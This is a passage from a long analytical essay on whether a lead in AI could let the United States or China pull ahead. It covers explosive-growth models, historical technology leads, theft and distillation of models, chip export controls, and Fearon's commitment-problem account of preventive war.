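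| 15% | Top of Amodei's range | 2.7 | 7 |
| 20% | – | 4.2 | 5 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 9.3 | 3 |
| 100% | Douglas | About 690 | 1 |

Britain's advantage in manufacturing growth falls between the first two rows. A lead of that size can change the balance of power, but it takes decades, which gives rivals time to respond. A sudden shift requires a lead roughly as large as the one in the fourth row, or larger.

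Even if an AI lead made one state's economy grow much faster, its military strength would lag behind its economy, because most of an arsenal was bought in earlier years. Suppose two rival states always spend the same share of output on weapons, the weapons last 20 years, and both economies grew by 4 percent a year until the leader's growth jumped to 20 percent. Ten years after the jump, the leader's economy is 4.2 times as large as its rival's, but its arsenal is only 1.9 times as large. The leader could shorten the lag by spending a larger share of output on weapons. The United States raised military spending from about 2 percent of output in 1940 to more than a third by 1944.

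In 2025 American output was about $31 trillion and Chinese output about $20 trillion at market exchange rates. If China grew by 8 percent a year and the United States by 4, China would catch up in about 12 years. China's economy is already larger when adjusted for its lower prices, and that comparison matters for an army that buys its shells and pays its soldiers at home.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

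Growth of 20 percent or more would require a change in how economies work. A factory owner who doubles the machines but can't hire more people gains little, so the supply of workers limits growth. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, an economy could use its output to build more robots and chips, which would add to its workforce and produce more output.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, follows this feedback to its limit in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the leader in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

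Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant that sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one economy starts with 60 units of output, initially growing by 6 percent a year, and another starts with 40 units, initially growing by 4 percent. After ten years they have 150 and 67 units. After 15 years they have 600 and 100, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 1.5. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output before the end of year 17, so physical limits would have to end the process.

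For one country to leave all the others behind in this way, several things must be true:

- AI and robots can do nearly all mental and physical work.
- Growth keeps accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster.
- The leader, alone or with allies, has more than half of world output.
- It is willing to give up some trade, and some output, for a while.
- It can stop other countries from copying its technology.
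- Nobody uses force to stop it.

The leader needs more than half of world output because the other countries could otherwise trade with one another, act as one larger economy and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

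That precedent is weaker than it looks. An eightfold rise fits the usual estimates only if the 1870 figure includes the whole British Empire, and half of the empire's output came from conquered India. Britain's own share of world output rose from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870. The same relative gain would give the United States about 53 percent, just over half, and Britain's gain took 170 years.

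Davidson also accepts that no country can make everything it needs. He supposes that a break in trade might cut every country's output to a third for a time, which would leave their shares unchanged. But the losses might be unequal. If a leader began with 55 percent of world output, and its output fell to a third while everyone else's fell only to half, its share would drop to about 45 percent, and the same feedback would then favour its rivals.

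Davidson is least certain about how much other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, acting against authoritarian countries, is most likely to try.

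A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, because few people would know anything worth stealing. This is plausible for software but much less so for robots and machine tools, which a rival can buy and take apart.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if it built its own robot workers and reinvested everything it made. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as electricity for aluminium smelting. He finds that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

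Binder assumes that the only new invention is AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks, not counting power, repairs and computing. He may well be right about the long run, but today's robots are far less reliable than that example requires, and some of the inputs he relies on, such as building permits and skilled electricians, may stay scarce for years.

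He writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. American models lead Chinese ones by seven months, which in such an economy would mean about 1.5 times the production. Both figures apply only once rapid doubling is under way. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first. At that speed, a seven-month lead would mean about 10 percent more production.

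*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to such forecasts, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should yet be highly confident that explosive growth will happen. That still seems fair, because AI's rapid progress since then has been mostly in software.

### The argument that diffusion decides

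In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, one like electricity that keeps improving and has uses in most industries, makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy. He argues that this spread depends largely on how many ordinary engineers know how to use the technology. He therefore thinks that asking which country will invent the best AI is the wrong question.

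*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, goes through his historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to work across many trades. In the late 19th century Germany had the more brilliant chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and became the leading economy, although American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Computers then spread more widely through American business, and Japan fell back.

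Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because its computer scientists work in a wider range of industries. The reviewers find the history persuasive but raise good objections. Daniel Drezner points out that people often can't identify a general-purpose technology until afterwards, and that the theory gives governments little to act on. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up partly because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match total US output. Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65 percent the size of America's, still a smaller share than Japan's at its peak.

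Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers, which is the hardest question for the theory. Electricity spread slowly because factories had to be redesigned and people had to learn how. If AI can do the engineer's job, it could supply the skill whose shortage slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Binder makes this argument, comparing the spread of AGI to the arrival of skilled workers.

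Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the best reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the models do. In medicine, for instance, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as fixed and want researchers to look for safe ways to speed up testing. They also report that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Two of them had argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the large economic effects would take decades. Their November essay does not estimate how many years these effects will take.

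Binder treats a few years of slow adoption as trivial because they would only postpone the boom. But for two rivals seven months apart, a difference of a year or two in adoption could decide which booms first.

### What the United States and China each have

In the fast view, factories, electricity and robots are decisive, while Ding puts more weight on skills and adoption. The robot figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics, the graduate figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI user figures from Microsoft.

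| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | About 72% of world total | About 10% |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2024 | About 17% | About 28% |
| New science and engineering graduates, 2020 | About 0.8 million | About 3.6 million |
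| Working-age people using AI, late 2025 | About 28% | About 16% |

Some of these comparisons are rough. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own products, which are less common in China, so the Chinese figure may be too low. Also, not every graduate is an engineer who can install AI in a hospital or a bank. China aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and devices by 2027, but that target does little to show whether the users become more productive.

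If AI stays mainly a tool for office work, the United States is better placed because it has most of the chips, a large service economy and wider use of AI. If robots begin to multiply, China's advantages matter more. Its manufacturing output is about 1.65 times America's. Even if output doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need to start nearly nine months earlier to draw level. At the slower pace of an early build-out, it would need a head start of almost three years. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

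That calculation leaves out the chips that robots and their AI controllers would need. If China had ten million robots but too little computing power to run them well, it would not get full use of its factories. The American position therefore depends on chips more than on any other input.

### What AI has added so far

The measured effects are still much closer to the slow view than the fast one. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries, *Firm Data on AI* (2026) found that about 70 percent of firms were using AI, but more than 80 percent had seen no effect on their productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. At that rate, less than half a percent a year, a country would be about 5 percent ahead after a decade if its rival gained nothing.

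Gains are larger on individual tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour. Such gains can disappear within a company if, for example, staff write reports faster but managers take just as long to approve them.

The national figures show some signs of a change. Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and partly credited AI. One good year is weak evidence, because productivity also jumps when companies cut staff or economists revise the employment data.

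AI has had a clearer effect on spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. But this figure reflects the cost of building data centres, and is a poor measure of what AI produces once they are running. The United States also imports many of the chips and servers, so part of the spending adds to output in Taiwan and elsewhere.

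The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could pull countries apart as the industrial revolution did, and tracks investment, model performance and adoption. Many of these measures double every few months, but they don't show whether the investment will eventually pay off. Adoption is rising. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that the share of businesses paying for AI passed 50 percent in mid-2026 on an index from Ramp, a payments company, though Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than most firms.

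All of these figures describe models weaker than those now on sale, and companies need time to use a new model well. An analyst who expects a fast shift should look for its first signs in the output of industries that already use AI heavily, such as software, and in orders for robots and power equipment.

### How trade and materials could limit the gains

Trade tends to spread the benefits of an invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value they created in the second half of the 20th century, and that most of the rest went to consumers. AI companies might keep more if there were only one or two of them, but cheap Chinese models make that difficult. Suppose AI raised the leader's growth to 20 percent a year, and trade raised its rival's from 4 percent to 15. After ten years the leader's economy would be 1.5 times as large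 as the rival's, compared with 4.2 times if the rival's growth had stayed at 4 percent. Both countries would be far richer, and the balance between them would have moved about as much as in the 8 percent row of the table.

A government that leads in AI could refuse to share it, but rivals could also withhold materials that government needs. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets, which robots need for their motors. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and magnets containing them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

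Binder plays down shortages of this kind because mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would barely slow growth. He is probably right over ten years, since rare earths are fairly common in the ground and other countries can build refineries. Over two or three years, the price matters less than whether the material is available at all. If a new refinery and magnet factory took three years to build, a country with a seven-month lead in AI could lose that lead before producing its first robots.

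## Estimating how long a lead lasts

The value of a seven-month lead in AI would depend heavily on whether its owner could extend it to years or a rival could end it by copying a file. Past leads between great powers lasted from nine months to more than three decades. The table dates ships and aircraft from their entry into service and bombs from their first test.

| Technology | First | Rival | Lead | What ended or preserved it |
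|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Germany already had the shipyards, steelworks and gun makers |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | A Soviet crash programme, helped by spies, ended it |
| Hydrogen device of any kind | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Soviet physicists had worked on their own design since 1948 |
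| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Soviet physicists worked out the two-stage design in 1954 |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | About 33 years | The Soviet Union collapsed, and China at first lacked the skills |

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten heavy guns of a single size, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Older battleships mixed a few heavy guns with many lighter ones and could not match it at long range. Britain had more of these older ships than any other country, so it lost the most when *Dreadnought* outclassed them. Germany had a comparable ship within three years. Britain stayed ahead by building more of them, and when war came in August 1914 it had 29 such ships to Germany's 17, including battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured.

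The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which devices one compares. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, whereas an ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy ones. In the American "Mike" test of 1 November 1952, an atomic explosion compressed and ignited a separate stage of fusion fuel. The blast equalled 10.4 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. But Mike weighed more than 70 tonnes and needed refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid, so no aircraft could carry it. Soviet physicists tested a different design about nine months later, on 12 August 1953, with layers of solid fusion fuel wrapped around an atomic bomb. It was small enough for a bomber but had only about a twenty-fifth of Mike's power, and its designers could not scale it up very far. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, about three years after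 Mike.

The nine-month lead gave the United States almost no advantage, because it had no hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could drop until early 1954. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited before developing a hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after the Mike test, the United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

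The American lead in stealth was more valuable. F-117s, whose shape scatters radar waves away from the receiver, flew about 1,300 missions over Iraq in 1991 without a loss, although GAO later found that the Air Force had exaggerated how often the planes' bombs hit. The 33-year lead still overstates how hard stealth was to match, because for much of that time no rival that could afford to develop it was trying to. The gap of about 12 years between the American F-22 and China's J-20 entering service is a closer comparison. An analyst who uses a past lead as a guide should subtract the years before the rival made a serious effort.

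### What the atomic monopoly bought

For four years the United States had the world's only atomic bombs while it quarrelled with the Soviet Union over the future of Europe, but it had very few. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) lists 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of them were assembled. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, so a single team would have taken over three months to assemble all 50. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

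In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but none of the aircraft sent to Britain had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. President Truman refused to hand the country's atomic bombs over to the armed forces, and the Western allies supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

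Historians still disagree about whether the atomic monopoly gave the United States any leverage. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and it did not prevent the Berlin blockade. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. At the London conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the two sides reached no agreement. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reviewed the period in *Danger and Survival* (1988) and found little sign that the monopoly had won concessions.

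Stalin let the Berlin airlift continue although his forces could have stopped it. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway concludes that the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look like weakness. This fits what happened in Berlin better than the view that the bomb made no difference. But Stalin could also have feared a conventional war with a country whose economy was several times larger, and one crisis is not enough to tell the two fears apart. Early in 1950, a few months after the Soviet test, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. By then the communists had also won in China and American troops had left Korea, so the timing is only weak evidence that the monopoly had restrained him.

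American planners doubted that the bomb would win a war. The Harmon report, a secret military study of May 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It concluded that the attacks alone would neither make Moscow surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, but the American advantage in numbers lasted much longer. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. A rival's first test therefore marks the end of a monopoly but is little help in estimating when the two sides will become equal.

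### What shortens a lead and what prolongs it

A rival gains a great deal just from knowing that something is possible. After Hiroshima nobody could dismiss the bomb as out of reach, as German physicists had during the war. Publication also helps. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, which described how the Manhattan Project had made its uranium and plutonium. Spies can add the details that governments leave out, as Fuchs and Hall did.

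Information is of limited use to a country that cannot act on it. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and a Lockheed engineer used it in the 1970s to help design the F-117's shape. The Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service.

Industrial tools can be just as important. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how Moscow learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. The paper uses the case to show that industrial depth protects a lead, but in this case the protection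 lasted only until the Soviet Union bought the machines it lacked.

They argue more broadly that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Among 500 parts, there are about 125,000 pairs that could interfere with each other, and among 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. On the F-117, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high could make the aircraft visible to radar.

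Much of the skill needed to solve such problems is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. A country that steals the drawings still lacks a workforce with 20 years of experience. The Gillis also argue that a country copying the technology now needs specialized laboratories, test sites and machine tools that civilian industry cannot provide.

Two aircraft cases help in estimating how long a lead lasts. In 1944 three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. Soviet engineers took one apart and flew a copy in May 1947, less than two years after Stalin ordered it. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes a passage from the Gillis' article saying that Chinese hackers got into American networks in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and concludes that stolen blueprints would hardly let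 a rival build an equally advanced aircraft. Despite these intrusions, China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and early versions flew with Russian engines.

The political scientist Robert Farley objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that much of the military technology that spreads is considerably easier to master than stealth. He also thinks HMS *Dreadnought* was easy to copy because it mostly combined existing inventions. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reply in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the ship's turbines, steel and aiming equipment were all new or still in development, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. Their reply answers his point about the ship better than his point about easier weapons, since a country that cannot match a stealth fighter can still use missiles to threaten the airfields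 it flies from.

A lead in quality can also lose much of its value when the rival builds in large numbers. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* reports estimates of about 500 J-20s by mid-2026 and production of about 120 a year. At that rate, China would have nearly 1,000 by mid-2030. The United States stopped building the F-22 after fewer than 200, though it has many F-35s.

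### Copying an AI model

Building a leading AI model takes tacit skill and a large industry, much like building a fighter jet. But the finished model is a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours.

A thief would still need chips to run the model and skill to build the next one. Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind and steals the best American model on the day its training ends. Three months later, the Americans have a better model and the company is three months behind. After seven months, its own researchers have only reached the level of the stolen model, so the company is seven months behind again, unless the stolen model helped them work faster. A single theft therefore narrows the gap temporarily, while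 a thief who could take every new model would never fall far behind. If the chance of a theft were 5 percent a month, the leader would have a 70 percent chance of getting through seven months without one, and a 54 percent chance of getting through a year.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights, from hacking to bribing staff, but the best-documented thefts have involved other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with companies in China.

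The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes a scandal in November in which Nvidia's chief executive lost his job after reports about his private life. The US government is investigating whether a woman he had a relationship with helped China's spy agency and chip smugglers. Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper version of one's own model, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs.

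In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to distill American models (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The Chinese embassy replied that China's progress came from its own work and from international cooperation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also found that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

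The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is a reason not to rely on every detail, but it does not refute the main charge, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported.

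Distillation probably shortens the American lead considerably, perhaps by half if the Institute for Progress is right. But a company that relied entirely on distillation could not get far ahead of the models it copied.

Companies can block suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Copying also goes in the other direction. The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

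The Moonshot model was free to download, as are many Chinese models and some American ones. Open release limits how far any country can fall behind, because everyone can start from the best free model. Countries learn less from it about how to build a better model, because developers usually withhold their training data and much of their method.

People carry that kind of knowledge when they change jobs. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, moved to Samsung and then, in 2017, to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC later made far more advanced chips than most outsiders had expected. In AI, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025. Hiring one researcher can spare a company many failed experiments, but the company still has to get its own chips.

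### Controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to prolong its lead mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. The policy changed direction several times in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists conditions including a 25 percent tariff, tests in the United States and a cap on Chinese sales at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

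Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing had also restricted imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion buys only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. But even 80,000 would match the estimated computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The Chinese government was therefore keeping out a useful quantity of chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

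Chinese companies had meanwhile found other ways to use the best chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents technical evidence of this from November. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished weights. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while the newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others matched older chips.

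The evidence does not show where the Blackwell chips were. The companies could have rented them abroad, which many lawyers thought was legal, or used smuggled ones. On 1 October the authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), which describes the case, also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. Unemployment Labs estimates that a Blackwell chip costs about $70,000 and that the largest of the Chinese training runs used 2,000 to 3,000 chips. Smuggling on that scale is small beside the American industry, but a billion dollars would buy enough chips for more than four such runs, each large enough to train a competitive model.

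On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced a rule restricting the rental of computing power, which BIS (2026) said was meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires suppliers to have a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s. All the Blackwell training runs that Unemployment Labs measured would probably have exceeded it.

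The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised the companies that had built data centres for this purpose.

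### How much time the controls buy

Chinese executives believe the controls work. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But both executives want to buy chips, and neither said how large the effect is.

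The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so as a rough estimate, each doubling is worth a little over three months if all doublings count equally. If the new rule took away all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, the lead would grow by about that much for each resulting doubling of the advantage.

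- If that is a fifth of their total, the American advantage rises from 16 to 20 times, which adds about one month to the lead.
- If it is a third, as ChinaTalk estimates for training the most advanced models, the advantage rises to 24 times, which adds about two months.

Distillation might halve these gains. ChinaTalk's estimate of the value of remote access is much higher, at six months. The simple calculation could well be too low because it treats all chips as interchangeable. A company that loses its only large cluster of modern chips may be unable to train its next model at all. The rule takes time to work, since companies can keep using models they have already trained, and nobody has measured its effect yet.

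Controls also give a rival a reason to build its own industry, as Western restrictions did in the Soviet Union and East Germany after the Second World War. Nvidia's former chief executive, whose company stood to sell more without the controls, often made this argument. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, so for the next few years China will probably lose more from the controls than it gains from the added incentive, though that could easily reverse over ten years.

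### Limits on access to models

Washington has also tried to control the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how export law moved from chips to model weights and then to model access. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later but kept the underlying legal powers, and used them in June 2026.

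On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because the department treated the use of a model as an export.

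The US government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence.

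On 26 June the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). After talks with the government, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

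An 18-day order could not have delayed a company that copies models by much more than 18 days, and Moonshot still obtained its Fable 5 data. If American companies instead gave each new model only to vetted partners for three months, foreign developers would have to wait about three months longer to train on its answers, provided no partner leaked them. But the American companies would lose three months of wider sales, which help pay for the next model, and Chinese developers could use the time to train their own models.

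## Choosing a response to an expected shift

Washington's controls may add a few months to the American lead in AI, and China has to decide how to respond. The United States would face the same choice if China began to pull ahead. A state that expects to fall behind can race, sabotage its rival's work, prepare to absorb the shock, negotiate, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

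### Why a good bargain can fail

Suppose two states dispute a province. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and war would cost each side a fifth of the province's value. If the province is worth 1, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each state, so a peaceful split of 60 to 40 would leave both better off than war.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments can go to war. They may disagree about who would win, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Or they may have no such disagreement but be unable to rely on each other to keep a bargain, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later. It may sincerely promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise, and its future leaders will have both the power and a reason to ask for more.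 In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

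### When an attack pays

To calculate how large a shift has to be, let the stake be worth 1 in total over this year and all later years.

- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- *c* is what the war would cost it.
- *d* is the weight it puts on the future, so this year accounts for 1 − *d* of the stake's value and all later years for *d*.
- *D* is how far *p* will fall by next year.

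Attacking now is worth *p* − *c*. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole stake for this year, worth 1 − *d*. From next year the stronger rival has to offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is *p* − *D* − *c*. Attacking is therefore better when

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p − D − c)

which simplifies to

D > ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (1 − p + c)

This holds if, both now and next year, the state could win more than war would cost it. Fearon's article has an equivalent condition in different symbols.

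With *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.08. If the state's chance of winning is about to drop from 50 to 45 percent, waiting is worth 0.325 and attacking 0.3, so it waits. If the chance is about to drop to 40 percent, waiting is worth only 0.28, so it attacks.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In this example, losing 20 percentage points in one year would lead to war, but losing them evenly over ten years would not, because no single year's loss would reach the threshold. The state's confidence that the shift will happen also matters. A one-in-five chance of losing 25 points is an expected loss of 5 points, which is too small to justify an attack, while an even chance is an expected loss of 12.5 points. An analyst who exaggerates a rival's progress could therefore help to start a war.

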